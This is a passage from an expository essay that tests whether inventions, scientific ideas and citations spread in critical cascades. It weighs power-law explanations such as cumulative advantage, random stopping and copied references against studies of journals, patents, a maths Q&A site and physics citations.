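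Cumulative advantage is also a competing explanation for only some of the data. With fixed c and m, its exponent is always above 2, so it cannot produce the 3/2 exponent of a critical cascade. A citation count measures a paper's direct successors, while the 3/2 law describes the total size of a cascade. A few papers can have enormous numbers of direct successors whether the average number, R, is 0.5 or 1.

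Similar reasoning applies to whole regions. In *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance* (2023), Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues explain the growth of regional science with a model in which scientists gather where there are already many. They find no evidence that a region needs a critical mass (a minimum size, unrelated to the critical point) to stay dominant. They attribute departures from the expected growth to deliberate efforts to attract scientists, and show this for China in three fields.

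### Growth that stops at a random moment

A mechanism proposed by Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, can produce an exponent of exactly 3/2. Suppose that the literature on each research topic doubles every year, and that every topic has the same chance of ending at any moment, however large it is. If half the topics end within two years, then:

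- after two years, half the topics are still growing, and each has reached 4 times its original size;
- after four years, a quarter are still growing, at 16 times their original size;
- after six years, an eighth are still growing, at 64 times their original size.

Half of the topics that reach a given size go on to reach four times that size, so the share of topics that reach size x is 1/√x. About 10% reach a size of 100 and 1% reach 10,000. For critical cascades, the figures are 8% and 0.8%.

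In general, if topics grow at rate g, a topic reaches size x after a time (ln x)/g. If they stop at rate v, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−v(ln x)/g), and therefore

P(X > x) = x^(−v/g)

The exponent of the frequency is one higher, 1 + v/g, which is 3/2 when v = g/2.

Nothing here is near a critical point. Reed and Hughes also apply random stopping to the branching process itself. If R is 1.21, clearly supercritical, and an outside event ends the cascade with a probability of 9.1% at each generation, their formula gives an exponent of 3/2 for the size of the last generation. The formula also predicts ripples around the power law, which are very small in the case where Reed and Hughes could prove the ripples exist. A researcher who saw only the sizes might conclude that R was one.

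The same exponent of 3/2 appears even if topics never end. If every topic's paper count doubles each year and the number of topics doubles every two years, most topics are young and small on any given day, and the number of papers per topic follows a power law with that exponent. Reed and Hughes explain city sizes and incomes this way, because the numbers of settlements and earners have also grown over time.

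Their theory has passed a test that cumulative advantage has not. When growth is partly random, the model predicts a power law among the smallest items as well as the largest. Reed and Hughes looked for the one among the smallest in the populations of 19,399 American places and the incomes of 216 million Americans. They found it in both, and they say nobody had noticed it there before. They did not examine data on innovation, however, and research topics may not have a constant chance of stopping, as the theory assumes, since a large topic has more people with a reason to keep it going.

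Random stopping also gives an exponent of 3/2 only by coincidence, when the growth rate of topics is exactly twice the rate at which they stop. Critical cascades need no such match. Measuring 3/2 in one field would therefore prove little, but if many unrelated fields all gave 3/2, random stopping would be a poor explanation.

Newman also derives the exponent 3/2 from a walker who steps left or right with equal probability. The time until the walker first returns to the starting point follows a power law with that exponent. After 100 steps, 8.0% of walkers have not returned, the same as the share of critical cascades that reach 100 members. The shares match because a critical cascade is the same kind of walk. If one goes through its members one at a time, each step removes one member from those still waiting and adds that member's successors, which average one.

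The random walk is a rival explanation only if it describes the rise and fall of something other than a chain of events, such as the number of people working in a field. Newman applies it to how long biological genera survive, but advises skepticism. Gains and losses also have to balance on average, so this explanation, like criticality, leaves open what keeps them balanced.

### Ideas of unequal quality

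Perhaps some ideas are much better than others. Suppose that one idea in ten is a grade above the rest, one in a hundred is two grades above, and so on, and that each grade multiplies citations by about 3.2. Then one idea in a hundred gets 10 times the basic number of citations, and one in 10,000 gets 100 times. The frequency of citation counts falls as a power law with an exponent of 3, as it does for the 1981 papers, although no paper in this example affects how often people cite another. If each grade multiplied citations by 100, the exponent would be 3/2.

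Newman calls this mechanism a combination of exponentials. If the frequency of quality y falls as e^(−ay) and the response to it grows as e^(by), the response follows a power law with exponent 1 + a/b. Marković and Gros point out that exponential distributions are very common, and advise researchers to consider simple explanations like this before elaborate ones. If quality is normally distributed instead, the response is log-normal.

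This idea can explain almost any exponent, so it is hard to test unless someone can measure quality independently. Newman shows the value of such a check with the psychologist George Miller's explanation of word frequencies. Miller showed that random typing produces a power law, because the number of possible words rises exponentially with length while the frequency of each one falls exponentially. With 26 letters and a one-in-five chance of a space, the exponent is about 1.9, close to that of real text. But when Newman counted the words in *Moby-Dick* by length, the curve was closer to a log-normal than to an exponential, so Miller's theory comes close to the right exponent from an assumption that is false for English.

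### Many fields, each with its own R

Fields may also differ in R. Suppose R is spread evenly between zero and one, and nothing pushes any field towards the critical point. The mean cascade size in a field is 1/(1−R), so 10% of fields have a mean above 10 and 1% have a mean above 100. In general, the share of fields with a mean above x is 1/x, so the frequency of fields with a mean of x falls as 1/x².

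The same exponent holds for the cascades themselves. Averaging the size formula for Poisson successors over all values of R from zero to one gives

P(n) ≈ 1/(2n²)

for all but the smallest cascades. Spreading R evenly from zero to two gives the same law for the cascades that end, so R does not have to stop exactly at one. But if no field had an R above 0.9, the power law would break off at a few hundred events.

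Newman describes the general principle that if a quantity can take any value near zero, its reciprocal has a power-law tail with exponent 2. He doesn't apply this to cascades. His example is a simulated magnet above its critical temperature, where the fractional changes in magnetization have a measured exponent of 1.98.

An exponent of 2 is easy to tell from 3/2 given enough cascades. In the mixture, about 0.5% of cascades reach 100 events and about 0.005% reach 10,000, compared with about 8% and 0.8% at the critical point. Sorting the cascades by field would also help distinguish the two explanations. In the mixture, nearly all the cascades with a thousand or more events would come from the few fields with R above 0.9, while cascade sizes in each of the other fields would have a low cutoff. If every field organized itself to the critical point, each should produce large cascades now and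 then.

### Supercomputers

*Scale-free power-laws as interaction between progress and diffusion* (Hilbert, 2014) is one of the few papers that directly compare these explanations using data about technology. Hilbert ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by performance and found a power law between performance and rank. He considered several known mechanisms, including preferential attachment (another name for cumulative advantage), optimization and self-organized criticality, and rejected them all. The data on individual machines pointed to a different process, in which technology both improves and spreads exponentially.

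Suppose the fastest available machine doubles in speed every year, and the number of machines in each speed class also doubles every year. If there is one machine in the top class today, there are two at half its speed, four at a quarter of its speed and so on. Each time the speed halves, a machine's rank, counted from the fastest, roughly doubles, so the frequency of speeds follows a power law with an exponent of 2. If the number of machines in each class took two years to double, the exponent would be 3/2.

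Exponential diffusion is also a reason to doubt criticality in this case. At R = 1, the average number of new adopters would stay constant across generations, but in Hilbert's account it keeps growing. His study covers only the 500 best examples of one technology, so it does not rule out critical cascades elsewhere.

Marković and Gros describe two other mechanisms that produce power laws without critical dynamics. In highly optimized tolerance, proposed by Jean Carlson and John Doyle, power laws arise in systems that design or evolution has optimized for an uncertain environment. In the coherent noise model, outside stress acts on the whole system at once, and large events occur when the stress is strong. An economic equivalent would be a war or an oil shock that forced many firms to change their technology at the same time, even if no firm influenced another.

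### Testing for a power law

Because a power law can have many causes, researchers first need to know whether the data follow one. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives a three-step test for this.

1. They look for the point where the power law begins, since it usually holds only for the larger values. For each candidate starting point x₀, they estimate the exponent from the N values above it as α = 1 + N/Σ ln(xᵢ/x₀). They keep the starting point that brings the fitted curve closest to the data.
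2. They generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit each of these in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that lie further from their own fit than the real data do. If it is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law. A high value here is good for the hypothesis, contrary to the usual practice.
3. They compare the power law with other distributions, such as the log-normal, by calculating how probable the data are under each. A second p-value shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

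The procedure replaces the common practice of fitting a straight line to the points on a log-log plot. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and fitted lines to histograms of them. The slopes gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5, and the error estimates did not reveal the problem, while their own formula gave 2.5. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also warns that line-fitting can be grossly wrong. Samples of 100 numbers from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution all looked roughly straight on a log-log plot, and the second step of the test did not distinguish them either, because 100 numbers are too few.

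Clauset and colleagues applied the test to 24 data sets that others had claimed as power laws. They rejected the power law for seven and found it plausible for 17. Here are five of the results:

| Data | Items | Power law starts at | Exponent | p for the power law | Log-normal by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Moby-Dick* | 18,855 | 7 uses | 1.95 | 0.49 | no clear difference |
| Citations to papers of 1981 | 415,229 | 160 citations | 3.16 | 0.20 | no clear difference |
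| Papers per mathematician | 401,445 | 133 papers | 4.3 | 0.90 | no clear difference |
| Wildfires on US federal land | 203,785 | 6,324 acres | 2.2 | 0.05 | fits better |
| Earthquakes in California | 19,302 | amplitude of 794 | 1.64 | 0.00 | fits better |

For citations, the power law passes the test but covers only about 3,455 papers, less than 1% of the total. A log-normal fits these papers just as well (p = 0.89 for the difference). Clauset and colleagues rule out the exponential and Poisson distributions. They call the stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential, plausible for citations in one paragraph and ruled out in the next. Their p-value for it is 0.09, which is borderline. They rate the support for a power law as "moderate". Earlier estimates of the exponent from the same data were 2.5 and 2.9, and neither agrees with their 3.16.

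Only the word frequencies were rated "good", and even for them the comparison with the log-normal was inconclusive. Over realistic ranges, a log-normal and a power law are so similar that no test is likely to distinguish them without an extremely large sample.

A power law with an exponential cutoff fits the data on wildfires and earthquakes, two standard examples of self-organized criticality, far better than a pure power law does. This is weaker evidence against self-organized criticality than it looks, because a slightly subcritical or finite system would have such a cutoff.

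Whether this matters depends on the question. Clauset and colleagues say that an engineer planning a network may need to know only that the tail is heavy. But the choice of distribution can greatly change estimates of how often events much larger than those on record will occur. It also matters for inferring the mechanism, though even a perfect power law would not rule out any of the mechanisms above.

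### What physicists now claim

Many physicists have become more cautious about self-organized criticality. Pruessner's book-length review, *Self-Organised Criticality*, concludes that it is probably less common than its founders imagined and that few experiments have found solid evidence of scaling. He thinks the many reports of distributions that are close to a power law, but not quite one, still need some other explanation. He does reject the view that self-organized criticality doesn't exist. He finds it very convincing in superconductors, where magnetic flux moves in sudden avalanches, and considers it certain in two computer models, the Manna model (a sandpile whose toppling grains go to randomly chosen neighbours) and the Oslo model (a pile whose thresholds change at random).

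Pruessner complains that people have used "self-organized criticality" for any system with avalanches or thresholds, or for any broad distribution. He would reserve the term for a mechanism that drives a system to a critical point and keeps it there. By this standard, labeling a power law in patents or citations "self-organized criticality" does not explain it.

He also asks what such an explanation would change. If biological evolution is self-organized and critical, for instance, there may be no point in looking for an outside cause of each mass extinction. The same would be true of great bursts of invention if technology evolves this way, so historians of technology have good reason to care whether it does.

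The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who helped devise the test, is blunter in his online notes, *Self-Organized Criticality* (2025). He calls self-organized criticality one of many ways to get a power law and "not 'how nature works'", a reference to the title of the physicist Per Bak's book on the subject. He also conjectures that Reed and Hughes's mechanism could explain avalanche sizes.

### Evidence beyond a straight line

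Shalizi suggests following individual avalanches over time. This would also work for innovations, because papers and patents have dates. If random stopping explains the sizes, each cascade should grow exponentially until something ends it. At a critical point, the surviving cascades grow only in proportion to their age, and the exponent for durations must be consistent with the exponent for sizes.

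Marković and Gros recommend looking at more than the exponent. Different types of critical system often have nearly the same exponents, but the full shapes of their distributions, including the cutoffs, can differ considerably. If a field's size limits its cascades, as the grid's size does in the sandpile model, larger fields should have larger cutoffs, and their cascade-size distributions should coincide once each is rescaled by its cutoff. Marković and Gros also mention the waiting times between events and the correlations among events, which a plot of sizes doesn't show.

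Researchers can also check the assumptions of the rival explanations, as Newman did with the word lengths in *Moby-Dick*. They can measure whether a paper's chance of a new citation rises in proportion to the citations it already has, or whether large topics end as often as small ones. If these assumptions fail, the case for a critical point becomes stronger.

The most direct evidence for self-organization would be R returning to one after a disturbance. For example, a sudden rise in funding might let each paper prompt more follow-up work and push a field's R above one. If the field organizes itself, R should return to one even while the extra funding continues, and it should also return to one after a funding cut. Cumulative advantage, random stopping and differences in quality give no reason to expect R to settle at one.

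## Whether inventions and new ideas come in critical cascades

In a critical system, the size and duration of a burst of activity are related, so a test that uses both is much harder to pass by accident than a test for a power law in sizes alone.

### Sizes and durations together

Suppose that the frequency of cascades of size s falls as s^(−a), that the frequency of cascades lasting t generations falls as t^(−b), and that cascades lasting t generations have an average size proportional to t^γ. The share of cascades that last longer than t is then proportional to t^(−(b−1)). These are roughly the same cascades as the ones larger than t^γ, whose share is proportional to t^(−γ(a−1)). Both shares must fall at the same rate, so

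γ = (b − 1)/(a − 1)

For the simple critical cascade, with exponents of 3/2 for sizes and 2 for durations, γ is 2, so a cascade that lasts ten times as long is on average a hundred times as large. Researchers can measure γ directly by plotting average size against duration, and check whether it matches the value calculated from a and b.

Random stopping fails this test, because a constant chance of ending gives durations an exponential distribution.

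Two other rival explanations pass this test, at least in part. If R is spread evenly between zero and one across many fields, the chance that a cascade lasts longer than t falls as 1/t², so the frequency exponent for durations is 3. The size exponent is 2, which makes γ 2, just as at the critical point. The other rival is that the number of people working on a topic follows a random walk, and a burst lasts from when that number leaves zero until it returns. After t steps the number is typically around √t, so the total activity in the burst is around t^1.5. The exponents are 3/2 for durations and 4/3 for sizes, which give a γ of 1.5 and so match the growth in total activity exactly, even though nobody in this example prompts anybody else to do anything.

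| Process | Size exponent a | Duration exponent b | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cascade | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Many fields, R even between 0 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Random walk that returns to zero | 4/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Exponential growth that stops at random | depends on the rates | no power law | no power law |

A convincing result would therefore need power laws for both quantities, a measured γ that agrees with them, and exponents near 3/2 and 2. The last condition is the least strict, because critical systems whose branches often meet have other exponents. But a researcher who found different values would have to explain them and rule out the other rows of the table.

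### Changes in how journals cite each other

Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Discontinuities in Citation Relations among Journals*, looked for avalanches in the network of scientific journals. They used the *Journal Citation Reports* for 1994 to 2016, which count the citations from each journal to every other and grew from 5,765 journals to 11,487 over that period. They summed citations over three years at a time and dropped links with small counts, which left 844,476 links between journals for 2016.

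For each link they compared three successive periods, using a measure from information theory of how much one must revise an earlier distribution to arrive at a later one. They call a change a critical transition if the revisions from the first period to the second and from the second to the third add up to less than the direct revision from the first to the third. They interpret this as a sign that the link has lost its history. "Critical" here does not refer to R = 1. Such transitions are common, with 57% of links undergoing one in an average year, but most are tiny. In 2016 about 91% of all the values lay within a ten-thousandth of a bit of zero.

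In every year from 1998 to 2016, the 10,000 largest transitions fell close to a straight line on a log-log plot, with an exponent of about 0.7. Leydesdorff and colleagues suggest interpreting this as self-organized criticality, in which new manuscripts fall on the literature like grains of sand and occasionally set off a local rearrangement. For example, a group of renewable energy journals was linked mainly to journals on biomass in 2010, and to journals on construction, pollution and electrical power by 2016.

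The straight line is weak evidence for that reading. It covers about 1% of the links, and Leydesdorff and colleagues report that a log-normal and a Weibull distribution fit just as well. If they plotted each value against its rank, as the selection of a top 10,000 suggests, an exponent of 0.7 corresponds to a frequency exponent of about 2.4, far from 3/2. More importantly, each point on the plot is a change in a single link, whereas a cascade would be a set of changes that caused one another. They did not measure the size or duration of such sets.

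The closest thing to an avalanche in Leydesdorff and colleagues' data is a group of connected links that all changed strongly in the same year. With a cutoff of one thousandth of a bit, 4,207 links among 1,633 journals qualified in 2016. One group contained 1,532 of the journals, and the other 101 formed 40 small groups. A critical system should also have groups of all sizes in between. But Leydesdorff and colleagues call their cutoff arbitrary and say that such choices shape what one can observe of the avalanches. Some of the changes may also mean little. *Science* and *PLOS ONE*, for example, are among the journals with big changes because their mix of subjects varies from year to year.

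Moving the cutoff could even create a critical point, and with it a power law, in a network whose links are random. At the chosen cutoff, each journal has about five links on average. If the links joined journals at random, tracing them outwards from one journal would be a branching process with R near five, and almost every journal would belong to one group. Raising the cutoff until the same 1,633 journals had about one link each on average would bring this random network to R = 1, where group sizes follow a power law.

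The study does not rule out any of the rival mechanisms. It is weak evidence against a strict division of science into normal periods and revolutions, because the changes range continuously from small to large.

### Runs of new things

Another way to define an avalanche is to go through a record in order and mark each item as new or already seen. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, call an unbroken run of new items an avalanche of novelties, and an unbroken run of old ones an avalanche of non-novelties. The second kind is simply the gap between one novelty and the next. They applied this to seven records:

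- software projects, and the users working on them, on the code-hosting site GitHub in January 2015;
- hashtags, and the users posting them, in a one-week sample from Twitter;
- songs played by 1,000 users of the music site LastFM;
- words in 40,000 Wikipedia pages;
- words in 1,000 long English books from Project Gutenberg.

Runs of novelties were short in all seven, and their lengths span only about one order of magnitude, which is too narrow a range to establish a power law. The gaps span several orders of magnitude, so most of the analysis concerns them.

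Santoro and colleagues compared the gaps with an urn model that has no need of a critical point. The urn starts with N₀ balls, all of different colours. Each draw adds one item to the record, and the ball goes back with ρ extra balls of its colour, so common items become more common. If the colour is appearing for the first time, ν + 1 balls in brand-new colours also go in, because one novelty makes others possible. The version they used most puts in fewer copies after a novelty, so that the urn grows by the same number of balls at each step. The chance that draw number t is a novelty is then

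p(t) = (1 + ρt/N₀)^(ν/ρ − 1)

They chose the parameters by matching how the number of distinct items grows with the length of each record. With those parameters fixed, the model predicted the distribution of gaps.

The predictions matched all four GitHub and Twitter records. For LastFM, the real distribution had a slightly heavier tail than predicted. Wikipedia and the books had much heavier tails than one urn could produce, but Santoro and colleagues could reproduce them by simulating each page or book with its own urn and joining the results end to end. The heavy tail comes from switching between texts, since a new book brings new words. Only the pattern of short gaps in the books remained unexplained. The model's only special value of ν/ρ is 1, where the number of distinct items starts to grow in proportion to the length of the record. The fitted values ranged from 0.47 to 0.86, so the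 model did not need ν/ρ to be at a particular value to work.

This result supports explanations other than criticality, because it shows how a mixture of separate sources can create a heavy tail that no single source has. It also shows that fitting one distribution at a time can mislead. When Santoro and colleagues no longer required the urn to match vocabulary growth, a single urn reproduced the gaps in the whole Wikipedia collection, whereas they had previously needed thousands.

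They also cut each record at several lengths and rescaled the gaps by a power of the length. In every record, the curves for the different lengths then fell on top of one another. Physicists often look for such a collapse as a sign of a critical point, but the urn model predicts it without one.

The study provides little evidence about cascades in which one event prompts another, however. The GitHub record interleaves the actions of 880,000 users, so neighbouring entries usually come from strangers. If one developer's new project inspired three others, their projects would be scattered among thousands of unrelated actions, and the run would end at the first unrelated action. With the fitted parameters, about 8.5% of actions at the end of the month involve a project new to the record, so only about one run in 20,000 reaches five novelties. The runs would be short whether R were 0.2 or 1. A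 project also counts as new when it first appears in the January record, even if it is years old.

### The sizes and timing of patents

Economists studying patents have mostly looked at how much individual inventions are worth, using two very different measures, citations and monetary value. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) used both in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*. They counted citations to European and American patents and to a small set of patents on CT scanners, and collected estimates of monetary value from Dutch and British patent holders, along with Harvard's income from patent licences.

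They measured the tails of most of these data sets with the Hill estimator, choosing the cutoff from the data. This estimator is the formula of Clauset and colleagues without the added 1, so it gives the tail index, which is one lower than the frequency exponent.

The estimated power-law index for patents is between 3 and 5 for citations and about 0.7 for monetary value. With an index of 4, patents with ten times as many citations are 10,000 times rarer. With an index of 0.7, patents worth ten times as much are only five times rarer, and the mean value is infinite. Both results could describe the same inventions, but only if value rose as roughly the fourth to seventh power of citations.

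The money figures have an index of 0.7, close to the 0.5 of a critical cascade. But random stopping or differences in quality can also produce an index of 0.7, and a patent's income is not the number of inventions that descend from it. The index counts against plain cumulative advantage, which always gives an index above 1. The citation figures are compatible with cumulative advantage, but they count only direct successors, so they don't show whether R is near one.

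The strength of the evidence for a power law is also open to doubt. Silverberg and Verspagen say that the distributions resemble a log-normal overall, except that their tails are fatter. The Hill estimator returns an index for any sample, including one from a log-normal distribution, so the index alone cannot show whether the data follow a power law.

The timing of inventions gives more direct evidence about cascades. If invention were critical, patents should come in swarms, and even the largest swarms would need no outside cause. *Patents in the Long Run*, a study of patent records from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, suggests otherwise. It attributes the infrequent large shocks in these records mainly to the two World Wars, and questions whether patent systems follow a dynamic of their own. The coherent noise model describes this kind of externally driven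 burst. However, national totals combine many unrelated inventions, so they could easily hide a swarm in one industry. The wars' role in the largest shocks also doesn't show that smaller bursts have outside causes.

*The Fractal Geometry of Innovation* maps more than a century of American patents. It describes fractal patterns in where inventors are located and suggests that simple rules produce them. Such patterns could arise because inventors settle near other inventors, whether or not their inventions come in cascades.

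### Questions and answers about mathematics

The most complete attempt at the size-duration test is *The mechanisms of self-organised criticality in social processes of knowledge creation*, by Bosiljka Tadić, Marija Mitrović Dankulov and Roderick Melnik. They studied a question-and-answer website about mathematics. In the 15 months they simulated, 13,045 users posted 21,998 questions and 179,537 answers.

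They counted activity on the whole site in ten-minute steps. An avalanche starts when activity rises from zero and ends when it next drops to zero. Its duration is the time between those moments, and its size is the total activity during that time.

For avalanches longer than about ten steps, durations followed a power law with an exponent of 2, the value for a critical cascade. Shorter avalanches had a flatter distribution. The size exponent ranged from 1.33 to 1.93 across the real data and the simulations. Tadić and colleagues estimated these size exponents by fitting a curve that bends at small sizes and becomes a power law at large ones, and they report no comparison with a log-normal.

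If the duration exponent is 2, γ is 2 only when the size exponent is 1.5. A size exponent of 1.93 would give a γ of 1.1, and one of 1.33 would give 3. Tadić and colleagues give the formula linking the three exponents and plot average size against duration. They report that γ varies little between their settings and suggests rather narrow avalanches. They don't discuss whether γ in each case matches the value calculated from the other two exponents, a comparison that would make this a test.

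In the simulations, users arrive at the same pace as the site's real newcomers, and each can respond only to questions on a given set of mathematical subjects. When users knew more subjects, or when more of them arrived early on, large avalanches became more common and the exponents for both sizes and durations fell. This fits poorly with self-organized criticality, in which the drive (here, the arrival of users) should set how often cascades start but have little influence on the distribution of their sizes and durations. It suggests that newcomers arrive too quickly for one avalanche to finish before the next begins.

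In a control simulation, users ignored their expertise and responded to questions from anywhere on the site with a fixed probability. The distribution of sizes was still close to the real one. Part of the agreement with the data came from the inputs, because the simulated users' number of actions and the delays between them were also taken from the site's own records, which already have heavy tails.

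Tadić and colleagues also found that the sequence of avalanches is multifractal, meaning that its small and large fluctuations scale differently. But shuffling the avalanches into a random order barely changed this, and they accept that the multifractality may come only from the distribution of avalanche sizes.

The most useful suggestion from Tadić and colleagues is about relief, the part of the sandpile that is so hard to find in technology. Activity on a question stops once the answers contain enough knowledge, and it can resume when a newcomer brings more. On blogs, by contrast, angry comments can push an avalanche into the supercritical range. An answered question is a little like a box that has toppled, and this might well hold R down, but something would also have to raise R when it fell too low. They suggest that newcomers' knowledge does this, although they did not measure R or watch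 it return to one after a disturbance.

The study rules out some alternative explanations. If avalanches had a constant chance of stopping, their durations would follow an exponential distribution, which the data contradict. Cumulative advantage gives exponents above 2 for the number of links, but the exponents in the networks of users and questions are below 2. The remaining alternative explanation is the way Tadić and colleagues divided the record into avalanches.

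### Where one cascade ends and the next begins

The mathematics site received about three posts per ten-minute step on average. If these posts arrived independently at a steady rate, with none prompting another, about one step in 22 would be empty and a typical avalanche would last three and a half hours. At half that rate it would last about 45 minutes, and at double the rate more than three days. Even with independent posts, then, avalanches would differ greatly in length just because the site was busier at some times than at others.

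A changing posting rate can also give the right exponent. Each additional post per step multiplies the average length of an avalanche by e, about 2.7, and makes avalanches rarer by nearly the same factor. If the site spent equal amounts of time at each posting rate, the share of avalanches longer than t would fall as 1/t. The frequency exponent would then be 2, exactly what Tadić and colleagues measured. The posting rate would have to change slowly compared with the length of an avalanche, so a quiet period every night would cut this power law short. This effect could explain some of their result, but I would not claim that it explains all of it.

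The relationship between an avalanche's size and its duration can distinguish a critical cascade from activity without any triggering. Size grows as duration to the power γ, which is 2 in a critical cascade but close to 1 without triggering, because size is then roughly proportional to duration.

A badly chosen time step can also hide a critical point. Suppose that cascades on some site really are critical and that replies take about an hour. With steps of one minute, most posts would count as separate avalanches of size one, and the power law would vanish. With steps of one day, a busy site would never have an empty step, so the whole record would be a single avalanche. At some step length in between, the distribution may look like a power law over a decent range, and an analyst who settles on that length has in effect tuned the system by hand.

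None of these studies passes the joint test. Only Tadić and colleagues measured both sizes and durations, and their avalanches are busy periods on a whole website, in which unrelated questions overlap. Their records link each answer to a question and give it a time stamp, so someone could follow each chain of posts separately, repeat the count with time steps of five, twenty and sixty minutes, and check whether the exponents and γ stay the same.

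## How close citation cascades come to the critical point

Citations allow a more direct test than the shape of a distribution's tail. Every citation has a date and links two known papers, so researchers can try to measure R, the average number of further citations each one produces. Each cascade consists of citations to one particular paper. For example, a physicist reads the paper and cites it, two others find it in her reference list and cite it too, and the chain continues until nobody copies the reference any more.

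### Copied references

Misprints suggest that this copying is common. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) found misprints in 196 of the 4,301 citations that a famous physics paper had received by late 2002. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Authors rarely make the same misprint independently, so about 151 of the 196 (77%) were probably copied from other reference lists. The same calculation gives 58% for the 1987 paper that introduced the sandpile model. From twelve well-known papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that authors copy 70% to 90% of their references. This may be a little high, because authors who repeat their own mistakes also count as copiers.

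Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *A mathematical theory of citing*, turned copying into a branching process with three rules:

1. Scientists publish the same number of papers every year, each with 20 to 40 references.
2. They give a share α of their references to papers from the year before, chosen at random.
3. They copy the rest at random from the reference lists of the year before.

Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers a year with 30 references each, and α is 0.1. Of this year's 30,000 references, 3,000 cite last year's papers, and scientists copy the other 27,000 from last year's reference lists. Those lists also contain 30,000 references, so each one produces 0.9 new ones on average. In general, R = 1 − α, which is below one whenever α is above zero.

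The value of 0.1 comes from citation data that Derek de Solla Price published in 1965. A later data set suggests 0.15, which gives an R of 0.85. If the total number of references grows by 5% a year, each old reference has 5% more chances to be copied, and R rises from 0.9 to 0.945.

Unlike the technology models, this model has a quantity that limits R, as grains do in the sandpile. Reference lists have a limited length, so all the citations of one year compete for a fixed number of places in the next year's lists. But some of those places go to new papers at every step, so R stays a fixed distance below one, as in the sandpile that destroys some grains at every toppling.

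The distance from the critical point also depends on the length of a generation. Simkin and Roychowdhury chose one year for the time it takes to write a paper, but say it could be anywhere from half a year to two years. With half-year steps, about half as many references would go to papers from the previous step, and R would be about 0.95 instead of 0.9. Citations would still fade at about the same speed, since two steps at 0.95 reduce them about as much as one step at 0.9.

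### R as the share of copied citations

Misprints also give an estimate of R, through the share of references that authors copy. A subcritical cascade has one founder and an average of 1/(1−R) members, so a share R of all citations descends from other citations. If authors copy 80% of their references, R is about 0.8.

Michael Golosovsky and Sorin Solomon, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made a third estimate in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers* (2018) by dividing citations into two kinds. A citation is indirect if the citing paper also cites another paper that cites the same source, and direct otherwise. They tracked both kinds for 37 papers in *Physical Review B* and fitted an equation in which about 65% of the average physics paper's references are indirect.

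| Evidence | R | Average cascade size | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references that go to last year's papers | 0.85 to 0.9 | 7 to 10 | 80 to 190 |
| Repeated misprints | 0.7 to 0.9 | 3 to 10 | 18 to 190 |
| Direct and indirect references in physics | 0.65 | 3 | 12 |

All three estimates are well below one. The last two columns, calculated with the formulas for Poisson successors, show how little effect an average citation has.

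The indirect share may even overstate copying. Golosovsky and Solomon point out that an author who finds every reference independently would produce the same pattern, because recent papers on a subject tend to cite the same classics. Their classification therefore identifies only citations that could have been copied from another paper's reference list.

### Unequal papers

An average R of 0.9 can't explain the most famous papers, because it implies a cutoff of about 200 citations per paper, while real citation counts follow a power law into the thousands. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore gave each paper a fitness, the probability that an author who considers citing the paper will do so. They spread fitness evenly between 0 and 1 and kept α at 0.1.

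A paper's R is then proportional to its fitness. The fittest papers have an R of about 0.9975 and a cutoff of about 300,000 citations, while a paper with a fitness of 0.1 has an R of about 0.1 and soon stops being cited. The fittest papers must have an R this close to one because the average over all references is still 0.9. If their R were only 0.95, the average would be 0.78.

This model is the mixture of subcritical cascades described in the case against a critical point, with papers in place of fields. R varies evenly across papers from zero to almost one, which changes the exponent for citation counts from 3/2 to 2. A simulation with growth of 5% a year agreed well with the citations that papers published in *Physical Review D* in 1975 had received by 1997. A version without differences in fitness didn't fit, so chance and copying alone don't explain the citation counts.

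In this version, growth multiplies every R by 1.05, which raises it above one for about the fittest 5% of papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury calculate that about one paper in 400 would be cited forever. They are not sure whether such papers exist or are a "pathological feature" of the model, and they note that the result depends on the assumed distribution of fitness. If authors read only a fifth of the papers they cite, quality can affect only a fifth of citations, and no paper is supercritical at realistic growth rates.

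Even the supercritical papers would receive a falling share of all citations, since their R is slightly below the literature's growth factor of 1.05. Their citations rise every year only because the literature grows faster than their share shrinks.

### Runaway papers

Golosovsky and Solomon then looked for supercritical papers in actual citation records. Their main data set contains 40,195 physics papers published in 82 journals in 1984, with each paper's yearly citations up to 2008. As an example, they took the 89 papers with 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008, one of these had 40 citations and another, which introduced a method for modelling atoms in metals, had 2,254.

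Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, also fitted curves to a larger set, the 418,438 physics papers published from 1980 to 1989. A log-normal distribution did not fit above about 400 citations. A power law with an exponent of 3.15 fitted nearly all the papers, but the 190 papers with more than 1,000 citations, which they call runaways, had more citations than it predicted. A partly supercritical system should produce a separate group of very large cascades like this, beyond the power law.

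To find out how runaways arise, Golosovsky and Solomon, in *Stochastic dynamic model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process*, grouped the 1984 papers by their total number of citations, k, and examined the next year's counts. Under cumulative advantage, a paper's future depends only on its total and its age, so chance alone should separate papers with the same total. Among highly cited papers, the differences were far too large for that. The papers that had done well the year before also tended to do well again, and the correlation between successive years followed

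c = (k + 3)/(k + 60)

They built this into an equation for the expected number of citations next year:

(1 − c) × A × (k + 1.1)^h + c × (citations in the past year)

A falls roughly as the inverse square of the paper's age, and h rises from 1 to about 1.25 as the paper gets older. The first term is cumulative advantage with a slight bias towards the most cited papers. The second makes the process self-exciting, because each citation in the past year adds c to the expected number next year. For a paper with 10 citations c is about 0.2, for one with 60 it is about 0.5, and for one with 1,000 it is 0.95.

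#### Why the thresholds differ

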